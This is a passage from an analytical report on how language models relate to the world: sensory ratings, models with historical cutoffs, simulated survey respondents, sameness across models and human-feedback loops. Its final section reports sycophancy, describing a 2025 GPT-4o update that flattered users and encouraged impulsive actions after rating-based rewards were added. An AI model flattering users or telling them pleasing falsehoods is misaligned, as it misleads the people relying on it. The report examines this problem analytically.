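| GPT-4 and sighted | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 and blind | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Blind participants often explained their answers by what the maker wanted, for instance saying that fairy tale books are for children and "colors grab a kid's attention". GPT-4 gave more colors to the same kinds of objects, but its answers matched people's less closely. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that people and models learn about color from language in different ways. The right-hand column supports that only weakly, because with only 30 pairs the gap between 0.23 and 0.51 could easily be chance.

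These studies show that people can know a great deal about color without sight. They provide less evidence about what can be known without any senses, since blind participants can touch bananas, hear traffic and ask the people around them questions.

### How closely models match human ratings

Comparisons across many senses are closer to the situation of a text-only model. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used two large collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how exciting or pleasant they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses (including the sense of the body's interior) and through actions of five parts of the body. About 4,400 words appeared in both. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions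 to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. Each of the four models faced this test on every dimension:

| What the words were rated for | Tests in which the model did about as well as a person |
|---|---|
| Qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
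| The six senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movements of five body parts | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movements. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results were worst for movement because people rarely describe it, or because understanding it depends more on having a body.

According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 and Gemini learned from both images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. The models that learned from images did better, mainly on dimensions related to sight. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that correlations with human ratings of visual experience were 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. In the published version, how closely a dimension is tied to sight accounts for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of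 the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

There is only thin evidence that images supplied what the text had left out. The models in each pair differed in more than images, and their makers published few details. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that learned from text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better or larger-scale text training may explain part of GPT-4's advantage. Chalmers notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without images scored almost the same on exams such as law school tests.

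*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. The correlation between its ratings of visual experience and human ratings was −0.08, so being able to process images doesn't guarantee a good match. After the model was fine-tuned on human ratings of 2,358 words, the correlation for other words rose above 0.8 on 7 of the 11 sensorimotor dimensions. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved its ratings of English words, even for movements, which the Dutch ratings didn't cover.

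Fine-tuning gave the model no new felt experience. The ratings record what people say about their experience, and a model can learn to predict those reports as it learns anything else. These tests therefore measure knowledge about experience and can't show whether a system has experiences. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how raters use a scale from 0 to 5 rather than from learning about the senses. When Wu and colleagues taught the model similar material through questions and answers, its ratings barely improved.

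In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to give four properties or situations that came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice". They sorted the answers by type and compared them, noun by noun, with answers people had given in an earlier study. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models named far fewer feelings and inner states than people did, and many more words merely associated with the noun. Larger models were not reliably better.

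The people responded to German words and the models to English translations, which may have lowered the match, but a second experiment with other words gave a similar result (0.33 against 0.91). A stronger objection is that 0.97 describes group averages. A single person's four answers would match the group much less closely, and ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times than like ten people answering once.

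When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as emotion, taste and morality, the best correlation was about 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people. The models evidently encoded much of this information but used it only when prompted.

That difference matters for synthetic data because a model that writes training text is usually writing freely. If it leaves feelings out when it describes justice, the next model will be trained on descriptions with less anger and relief in them, and may leave out more in turn. Nobody in these studies trained a second model, and findings from lists of properties for abstract nouns may not apply to text about floods. If the problem is real, developers could reduce it by asking for feelings explicitly, as the rating experiment did, but they would get the feelings that people have usually reported. A resident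 might write that the cold water felt scalding at first, or that she was mainly embarrassed about the state of her kitchen, while a model asked to imagine a flood is more likely to write that she was cold and afraid.

### Knowing about pain and knowing how it feels

Mary's case supports the conclusion that a system without felt experience can't know what pain is like, at least on the accounts of Lewis and Loar. It gives no support to the conclusion that such a system can't know what causes pain or how people in pain behave, though the two conclusions are easy to confuse. By Jackson's own description, Mary knew exactly what makes people say "red".

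A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know that it hurts more than most injuries, that the pain comes in waves, and that patients pace the room because they can't find a comfortable position. She learned this from patients and textbooks, and a model can learn it from the same textbooks. This knowledge is what matters for deciding how urgently to treat someone.

The two kinds of knowledge aren't entirely separate, though, because remembered feelings help people answer new questions. Suppose the river town wants to put a steel handrail on the steps to the quay. Anyone who has gripped cold metal with wet hands can imagine a January morning and predict that people will let go of it. A model could reach the same answer from what people have written about cold metal. Where nobody has written anything relevant, a person can still imagine the situation, but a model has to guess or get the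 answer from someone. So even if Lewis's abilities involve no extra facts, they let people use felt experience as readily available evidence about how others will react.

### What a generated report of pain is evidence of

A patient's complaint is evidence of pain because pain is normally part of what causes it. Suppose one in ten people who take a new drug get burning pain in their feet. Of those who do, 80% mention it to their doctor, and so do 5% of the others, who have sore feet for some other reason or misunderstood the question. If a patient complains of burning feet, the chance that the drug is hurting her rises from 10% to 64%. (The numbers are illustrative.)

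Suppose a developer has a model write a thousand letters from imaginary patients on a new drug, and 300 of them mention burning feet. If the model was trained only on text written before anyone took the drug, it would have written the same letters whether or not the drug hurts anyone, so they give doctors no reason to change their estimate of whether it causes burning feet. The letters are evidence of what people have written about similar drugs, and they might be useful for teaching a program to recognize complaints. A model's summary of real patients' letters is different, because the patients' pain still affects what the summary contains.

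When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 why it had chosen a certain number of colors for an instruction manual, its answer began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". A sighted person who said this would be reporting a visual memory, whereas GPT-4's answer is evidence that people explain such judgements by saying what they have seen. GPT-4's estimate may still be good, but the explanation it gave isn't a reason to trust it.

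Models can also deny feeling anything. When Xu and colleagues asked ChatGPT how strongly it experienced things through the senses and body, it kept replying that it has no biological body, so they had to ask how strongly human beings experience them. The reply about the body is true, but a model's denial that it feels anything is no better as evidence than a claim to be in pain. Training on human writing makes complaints of pain likely, and later training can make denials likely, whether or not the model feels anything.

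Patients are imperfect witnesses too. Some hide their pain, some exaggerate it, and one person's seven out of ten is another's four. Even so, medicine has nothing better to check against. A river gauge can correct the residents' letters, but a researcher who proposes to measure pain from brain scans or facial expressions has to show that the measurements agree with what patients say. Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for facts about how things feel than for water levels. An archive of old reports will not always be enough, because when a new drug causes burning pain in the feet, the first evidence of that pain has to come from someone who feels it.

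## Facts that change and facts that people make

Premise 4 of the argument is that the world and human life change, so even an intact connection between a model and the world goes out of date. The side effects of a new drug are one example. Reusing a large body of old human writing in every round can keep a training loop from collapsing, but the models will then describe the world as it was when the last of that writing was collected. How serious this is depends on how fast facts change and whether a model can catch up without further training.

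### How fast an archive ages

If 5% of the facts in an archive stop being true each year, the share that still holds after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, or about 60% after ten years. That assumes every fact is equally likely to change, although the height of a hill obviously lasts longer than the price of a ferry ticket. Suppose instead that nine tenths of the facts never change, and that half of the remaining tenth go out of date in the first year, half of what is left in the second, and so on. This archive also loses 5% in its first year, but it hardly gets worse after the fifth:

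| Years since the archive closed | Still true if all facts are equally likely to change | Still true if only a tenth of facts change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% |

The numbers are illustrative. An encyclopedia is probably closer to the right-hand column, since much of it is about nature or the past. But people often ask about prices, officeholders and opening hours. After five years, the archive would still be 90% correct, but someone who asked only about the tenth of facts that change would get a correct answer about 3% of the time.

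A model can learn from old text which kinds of fact change, because a century of letters from one town will mention many mayors but only one river. It could then warn a user that the mayor it names may no longer be in office. To give that warning, it needs some idea of how much time has passed, and it still can't name the new mayor.

### Models with no knowledge after a set date

Researchers have built models that show what an old archive can and can't support. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Both teams had to train from scratch because telling a modern model to act as if its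 knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned later (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Other researchers have made series of such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models of this kind, lists a family with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. The family's makers built it so that a forecasting model couldn't have read about the outcome.

Both teams measured how well their models predicted short descriptions of later events. For each description, they added up the prediction penalty, converted it to bits and divided by the length of the text, so a higher score means a worse prediction. Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature and found that the average rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues scored 2,344 events since 1700 and found a similar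 rise around the cutoff dates of three historical models, while the score of a modern Llama model stayed nearly flat. Part of the rise may come from new vocabulary rather than the events themselves, since a word like "television" is hard to predict for a model trained on text that rarely uses it.

To find out which abilities suffer, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computing power. The twin scored higher on knowledge questions, but removing those that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. The two models performed similarly on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. An old archive can therefore teach a model these basic skills about as well as a new one can, and it mainly lacks later facts. The rest of the gap may have little to do with age, because talkie's text came from scanned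 pages full of transcription errors. In a separate experiment, training on machine-transcribed pages was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same pages.

Language goes out of date along with facts. Luo and colleagues used a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They first removed scenes that depended on modern life, which made almost no difference to the scores. They then had a recent Claude model rewrite the remaining scenes in the prose of the 1800s, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while a modern Qwen model's fell from 66% to 54%. The effect is limited, since Talkie's score hardly changed and the Qwen model was still ahead. But it suggests that a model confined to an archive would understand people's questions slightly less well as the language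 changed.

The historical models also do poorly on the history of their own periods. Luo and colleagues tested them on 1,744 events, requiring the correct year and some further information. Talkie succeeded on 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM on 6.2%. Recent models do much better on the same centuries. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, recent reasoning models scored above 90% on the knowledge tasks, well ahead of talkie. Training on newer text evidently doesn't have to displace a model's knowledge of earlier times, so there is little reason to exclude newer text to protect that knowledge.

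It was also difficult to keep later material out of the models. Talkie names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to periodicals that a library had cataloged under the year of their first issue. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, mentions a collection of pre-1424 texts in which a developer later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of the documents. Modern AI also influenced talkie, because Levine and colleagues used a Claude model to judge its answers during its later training. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in lists, like a present-day chatbot. These models therefore contain slightly more information about later times than their dates suggest.

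Reasoning forward from old knowledge gives uneven results. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, talkie predicted for one user that another world war would begin in 1936. That is three years off, but it also predicted that the sun would stop shining by 1999, so the first answer was probably luck. The same article quotes Duvenaud as saying the model isn't yet capable enough to work out its own cutoff date. It therefore can't reliably give the warning about the mayor.

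*TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that a model trained on nineteenth-century text, when asked about a "computer", described a diseased lung. The researchers explain that in 1875 computation appeared mostly in tables of mortality and medical statistics, and they regard the answer as a logical inference from the model's limited knowledge. This seems generous, because weak models also produce odd associations for familiar words, and the smallest historical models that Luo and colleagues tested could answer almost no questions about their own period. But the example shows how a word can become misleading even when the text containing it stays the same.

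### Looking things up during use

Many chat systems can now search the web before they answer. Software sends the model's query to a search engine and adds text from the results to the model's input. The model's parameters don't change, so it has the new information only while that text remains in its input. This still counts as ongoing contact with the world, since a change in the world can change the answer. For a single fact, such as the name of a town's mayor, searching is often better than retraining because it takes seconds and the user can check the source.

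Search works less well when nothing prompts the model to use it. Suppose 60% of a model's facts still hold and a search gives the right answer 90% of the time. If nothing indicates which facts are out of date and the model searches on a random three quarters of questions, it will be right 82.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6). More than half of the errors will come from questions it didn't look up. In practice, these may be questions that don't seem to be about anything recent. Someone who asks for help planning a spring fair in the river town may get a plan that avoids the church steps because they flood. The model would find the flood wall immediately if it searched for one, but nothing in the request prompts it to check whether the steps still flood.

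A second difficulty is that a page is useful only to a reader with enough background to understand it. Levine and colleagues tested something similar by showing a few Python programs to models trained on text from before 1931 and asking them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models' correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. In the most impressive case, a model was shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models of the same design trained on the web, which contains plenty of code, did far better. Seeing examples at the time of use therefore did not replace learning from many programs beforehand. However, the historical models improved steadily with size, and today's leading systems are much more capable, so they may need less background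 to make sense of a new development.

Search also works only if someone or something has recorded the change. A web page about the flood wall exists because a resident, an official or an automatic system put it there. Developers who stop collecting new text because their models can search still depend on other people to keep the web up to date.

### Facts that exist because people accept them

A model could learn about a flood wall from a camera. It is harder to see how a camera could show what counts as money in the town. John Searle, the philosopher who imagined the Chinese room, gave an influential account of such facts in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He distinguished "brute facts", such as the presence of snow on a mountain, from "institutional facts", such as a piece of paper being a five-dollar bill. Institutional facts follow a rule:

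X counts as Y in context C

Here X might be a piece of paper from a particular printing office, Y is money, and C is the United States. The paper can pay a debt only because people accept that it can and expect others to accept it too, whereas a wall can stop water because of its height and weight. People don't have to approve of the arrangement, only go along with it. The rule can also apply to its own results. For example, certain sounds count as a promise, some promises count as a contract, and a certain kind of contract counts as a marriage.

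People's attitudes thus help make the fact true, whereas a resident's opinion about the water level has no effect on the river. If everyone in the town stopped accepting banknotes, a scanner that reads watermarks and serial numbers would give the same readings as before. It therefore fails the test of contact from the start of this report. The shops' cash registers would record the change at once, but only because they record what customers and shopkeepers do.

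On Searle's account, then, an instrument can detect a fact that consists partly of people's attitudes only by recording something about those people, but it doesn't need their writing. A log of payments would show a model which currency the town uses, even if nobody had described it. Similarly, if more and more residents ask taxi drivers for "the Widow" when they want the newer bridge, the name comes to mean that bridge, and a record of their journeys could reveal the change. The old letters weren't mistaken, because the name meant something else when people wrote them.

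Some cases don't fit the simple version of the account. A coin that rolls behind a machine at the mint is money even if nobody ever sees it, so people must be accepting the rule rather than each coin. The philosopher Amie Thomasson raised the more serious objection that a country can be in a recession before anyone believes it, and even if nobody there has the concept. People can therefore be wrong about some facts that exist only because of them, and good economic statistics may be more reliable than opinion surveys. Recessions still consist of what people buy, make and owe, so the statistics depend on data about people.

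Some social facts don't need constant checking. A statute usually stays in force until a legislature or court changes it, and most words mean roughly what they meant a decade ago. An archive of such facts may be adequate for years, but it can't show whether they have changed since it was compiled.

### Asking simulated people

If social facts depend on what people think and do, a model that predicted this accurately might remove the need to keep asking them. In an early test by political scientists, *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in American election surveys, with details such as age, race and party, and had it answer as those people. Its answers reproduced many of the patterns in the real data, such as which groups tended to support which candidate. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee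 and colleagues had ChatGPT play survey participants and rate political and social groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to those in the real survey, but the answers varied less than real people's, the relationships among them were often wrong, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later. Developers have since replaced both models.

One response is that a few demographic details provide too little information. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested much fuller descriptions. Each of their digital twins was a language model given one real person's answers to over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects, then asked to answer new questions as that person would. In 19 new studies, they put the same questions to 1,784 people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness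 to share a news article.

The researchers scored accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the whole scale. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 0.83. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. It measures whether twins give higher ratings for the people who themselves gave higher ratings. The table compares full twins with simpler alternatives:

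| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy above 0.7 is less impressive when compared with the accuracy of random numbers. Adding the extra information to the demographic facts did not significantly change accuracy, though it improved the correlation. A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation among people. Even a perfect twin wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because people give somewhat different answers when asked the same question twice, but the participants' answers to the original questions had been fairly stable.

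The twins did little better on averages. Their average answer typically differed from the people's by about a third of a standard deviation. A random sample of ten people would give an error of about that size, as Peng and colleagues note, so for many purposes it would be simpler to ask ten people.

Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the main results and also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its sampling temperature set to zero. Models from later in 2026 might do better, but one finding suggests a problem that greater ability won't necessarily solve. People tend to stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call a default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment and none in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.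 The model could reproduce published findings about people, but that is of little use for learning something new about them.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found the same in a survey about trust in the health care system, where twins' answers clustered near the middle of the scale. On two questions, the twins expressed much less distrust than people did.

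This loss of variety matters for social facts because what a group does can depend on its least typical members. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with an example about riots, which applies equally well to bank runs. Suppose a bank has 100 customers. One will withdraw her money regardless of the others, the next will do so once one person has, the next once two people have, and so on up to 99. Each withdrawal sets off the next until everyone has withdrawn. But if the customer who was waiting for one withdrawal waits for two instead, the first customer withdraws and nobody follows, even though the average number of withdrawals that customers wait for has changed by only 0.01.

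If twins of the original 100 customers had the same average but half the spread, the least patient twin would wait for about 25 withdrawals, so none of them would start withdrawing. A survey of the twins would give the right average but lead an analyst to expect no run when the bank is about to fail.

### When different models give the same answer

Someone might try to restore the variety by asking many different models. This helps only if their errors differ. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 models would be about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. (The correlation is illustrative.)

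Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how alike models' answers are. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as a request for a product description. They then converted every answer to a vector, using a program designed to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors, and calculated the similarity of pairs of vectors, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

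Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such pairs mostly answer different requests, so they have no topic or vocabulary in common. They looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These still had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Much of the measured sameness therefore comes simply from answering the same question. (Jiang and colleagues now describe their random pairs as only a reference for the scale.)

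The answers are still somewhat alike after this correction. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share among Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. The metaphors about time show the similarity more directly. Jiang and colleagues had described the answers as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of those answers, and found that 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the answers were, if anything, more concentrated than it suggested.

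Neither team knows whether people would be more varied. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and most people asked for a metaphor might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small group of online workers, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and discarded them. Prompts asking for originality made the most common idea less dominant, but the team did not find a significant increase in the number of different ideas. The study gives developers good reason not to treat a group of models as a group of independent people, but it doesn't show how much less varied the models are than people.

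Differences among models can matter in training as well. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, then pooled the copies' output and redistributed it for the next round of training. A single model did best for the first few rounds, but four did best over all ten. The copies started out identical, so even modest differences in their training helped them limit one another's errors. But the test text was a fixed set of old Wikipedia passages, so the experiment measured how well the group preserved an archive. Sixteen models trained on letters that end in 2015 could correct one another's mistakes about the old bridge, but they would all be wrong about the flood wall.

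### Whether thought needs another thinker

Donald Davidson, who denied that different minds could inhabit separate worlds, argued that people matter for a more basic reason. In essays such as "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), he claimed that a creature that had never interacted with another creature about the world they shared would have no thoughts, not even about rivers.

Davidson began by asking what a response is a response to. When a dog has learned to expect food at the sound of a bell, the bell, the vibrations in the air and the signals in the dog's ears all cause its reaction. Nothing about the dog alone seems to make one of these causes the object of a thought. But if a second creature reacts to both the bell and the dog, the causes of the two creatures' reactions meet at the bell, which gives us a reason to say that both are reacting to it. Davidson called this arrangement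 triangulation.

Davidson then argued that believing something requires the idea that the belief could be false. A lone creature's actions may succeed or fail, but he saw no way for it to form the idea of a mistake. If two creatures usually react alike and one day only one of them reacts, the difference could give them the idea that one of them is wrong. For that, each must know that the other is reacting to the same thing, and he thought they could know this only by communicating.

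Davidson's best-known illustration of why history matters came a few years earlier, in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and destroys Davidson's body. By coincidence, it also rearranges the molecules of a nearby tree into an exact copy of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to go on writing philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognize the friends, because he has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by the word "house", because he never learned it from houses or from people talking about them. A language model with the randomly generated parameters that Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined would be like Swampman. An ordinary language model is in a better position, because its words came from people who had used them to talk to one another about real things. Davidson would still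 have asked whether the model itself had ever taken part in such an exchange.

Tyler Burge objected that babies and many animals perceive objects around them, and that scientists can explain which objects they perceive without mentioning a second creature. A single creature can also do some of the triangulating alone, since an object in its hand causes both what it sees and what it feels. Even with a second creature, it remains unclear why a thought is about the bell rather than the sound waves close to it, which also cause both creatures' reactions. On the idea of a mistake, critics point to surprise. A dog that expects a stair where there isn't one corrects its expectation when its paw hits the floor. Davidson replied that being surprised is different from realizing that one's belief was false. That may be true, but his conclusion is then mainly about a demanding kind of thought that dogs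 and babies lack.

Many philosophers also find Davidson's verdict on Swampman hard to believe. If Swampman asked for water, drank it and said he felt better, it would be odd to insist that he had wanted nothing. Daniel Dennett thought the case was too improbable to teach us anything. Davidson himself later wrote that Swampman embarrassed him, because stories about things that never happen are a poor test of concepts like thought.

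Even if Davidson was right, his argument supports the need for contact through people, but it doesn't show that the contact must continue. Someone who learned to speak before a shipwreck can go on thinking alone on an island for years, though many of her thoughts about her home town will be out of date. The argument also requires more than a supply of text. In Davidson's triangle, both parties respond to the same thing and to each other, as when a user and a model work on one file and correct each other's mistakes. A person who rates finished answers about a river, but can't see the river or question the model, provides much less of this.

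## Human feedback as an anchor

People's judgement can enter training when they rate finished answers, write answers themselves, correct mistakes or decide what a system should do. How much a model can learn from people depends on the form of their feedback.

Suppose visitors who ask a model about the river town still get the answer that the church steps flood every spring, although the wall built in 2019 keeps them dry. Residents, engineers and the town council could all object, and some of their objections would be far more useful than others for training the next version of the model.

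### What each kind of feedback adds

A resident might see two answers and pick the better one. Her choice has only two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. A million such choices would fit in 125 kilobytes, about the size of 20,000 words of plain text. A choice also can't add a fact that neither answer contains. If both answers say that the steps flood but neither mentions the wall, the model won't learn about the wall from her choice.

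Developers often interpret such choices with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a score *r* and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen, and a lead of about 0.41 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 60%. A reward model learns the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. Being true raises an answer's score only if it leads people to choose that answer. The scores also don't show disagreement between people, since they are the same whether everyone picks A 60% of the time or 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

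One bit is the maximum, and a typical choice says much less about the facts. If one of two answers is accurate and a rater picks it 90% of the time, each choice provides about 0.53 bits about which one it is. A rater who picks it 60% of the time provides only about 0.03 bits. (Both figures assume that either answer was equally likely to be the accurate one.)

In a demonstration, a person writes the answer that the model should have given. The person can write that a wall has kept the steps dry since 2019, even if the wall has never appeared in any model's output. Writing a demonstration takes more work than choosing between answers, and its quality is limited by what the writer knows, so a resident who moved away in 2015 would make the same mistake as the model.

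A correction can be even more useful when it includes reasons. If the resident writes "The steps stay dry now because the wall holds the river back", her explanation is also evidence against the model's other claims about flooding behind the wall, such as those about the baker's cellar. But the developer has to train on her words, because a system that records the correction only as a thumbs-down loses the explanation.

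An engineer could reject the answer and attach the wall's plans and photographs from last spring. Others could then check her judgement, and the model could learn from the documents as well as her verdict. Without sources, even an expert's verdict may only repeat an old handbook that the model has also read.

Traces of use are records of what people do with an answer, such as copying it, asking again or ending the conversation. They arrive in large numbers without extra work, and they sometimes show consequences a rater could not have foreseen. If fair organizers keep deleting the warning about the steps, something is probably wrong with it. But the record doesn't show what, and a user who ends a conversation may be satisfied or may have given up.

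Interviews let people bring up things nobody thought to ask about, such as how the flood felt and which bridge they now call "the Widow". Surveys ask narrower questions but can reach a random sample of residents, whereas app ratings come only from users who choose to leave them.

People also decide what a system is for. The council might decide that a flood-warning system should put the lower quarter's safety first, even if that means more false alarms. That decision determines which errors the developers should try hardest to prevent, but it gives the model no information about how high the river is.

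### Loops in which people choose the output

People's choices between AI outputs can accumulate even when nobody sets out to train a reward model. Users of the image generator Midjourney typically get four pictures per request and enlarge the one they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes a public data set, JourneyDB, that collected pictures enlarged this way. A model trained on JourneyDB learns from machine-made images that people selected.

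Ferbach and colleagues worked out what happens when this repeats. In their theory, a model produces several candidates, a person chooses one by the Bradley–Terry rule extended to more than two options, and the next model trains on the chosen outputs. With a very large number of candidates, each round changes the share p(x) of an output *x* to

new p(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r over the current outputs)

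Outputs that score above this average become more common, and the rest become rarer. If training uses just the selected outputs, this continues until only the highest-scoring ones remain. Outputs that tie for the highest score all remain, so the loop removes variety only where people have a preference.

Suppose people choose a pleasing falsehood over the truth 60% of the time. Then e^r is 1.5 times as large for the falsehood, so each round multiplies its odds by 1.5. If the two answers start out equally common, the falsehood's odds after ten rounds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it makes up 98% of the answers. With only two candidates per choice, it spreads more slowly because people often face two copies of the same answer, but it still reaches 89%. If people chose the truth 60% of the time, the truth would spread just as fast.

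Ferbach and colleagues point out that this amounts to preference training. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human ratings usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With many candidates, *t* rounds of selection produce the same result as that training with a penalty of strength 1/*t*. The equivalent penalty therefore weakens with each round without anyone choosing to weaken it, and after ten rounds it is a tenth of what it was after one.

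Adding real data in every round limits the drift, but how well this protects the truth depends on what the real data contains. The table shows where the share of the falsehood settles in the example above. (These are our calculations from the update rule, for many candidates and an even start.)

| Share of real data in each round | If half the real data repeats the falsehood | If all the real data is true |
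|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 87% | 70% |
| 20% | 76% | 40% |
| 50% | 59% | 0% |

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if selected output is a small enough share of the training mixture. With four candidates per choice, the proof requires that share to be less than a quarter. Loops with more selected output may also be stable, but the proof doesn't cover them.

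The researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used a classifier in place of people to select 2,500 of every 50,000 generated images. When the classifier favored airplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another test, the classifier favored any image it could recognize confidently. The number of images in each class still became increasingly unequal, because some classes are easier to recognize than others. When two thirds of the training data was real, the numbers stayed roughly equal.

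People's tastes may also change as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory by letting preferences drift toward whatever the model currently produces. Without outside data, any output that starts with a large enough lead, both in the model and in people's taste, can take over completely, even if people would not otherwise have wanted it. With enough outside data in each round, the model and people's preferences end in the same state wherever they started. But because that data comes from a fixed source, it could hold both the model and its users to an outdated picture of the world.

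Some users may also select badly on purpose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator from such attacks.

Developers can protect a training loop better if they know which data came from people. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) studied learners that receive a mix of true labels and labels from earlier models, without knowing which are which. They proved that the standard method, fitting all the data as closely as possible, can stop improving once more than half the new labels come from models. Other methods can still find the right answer at any level of contamination, but the proof doesn't account for how much computing power they would need. Recording which feedback came from people avoids some of this difficulty.

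### When people approve of the wrong answer

The illustration depends on the assumption that people prefer a pleasing falsehood. Researchers study a closely related problem called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user who needs to hear something else.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI didn't measure how much the ratings contributed on their own.

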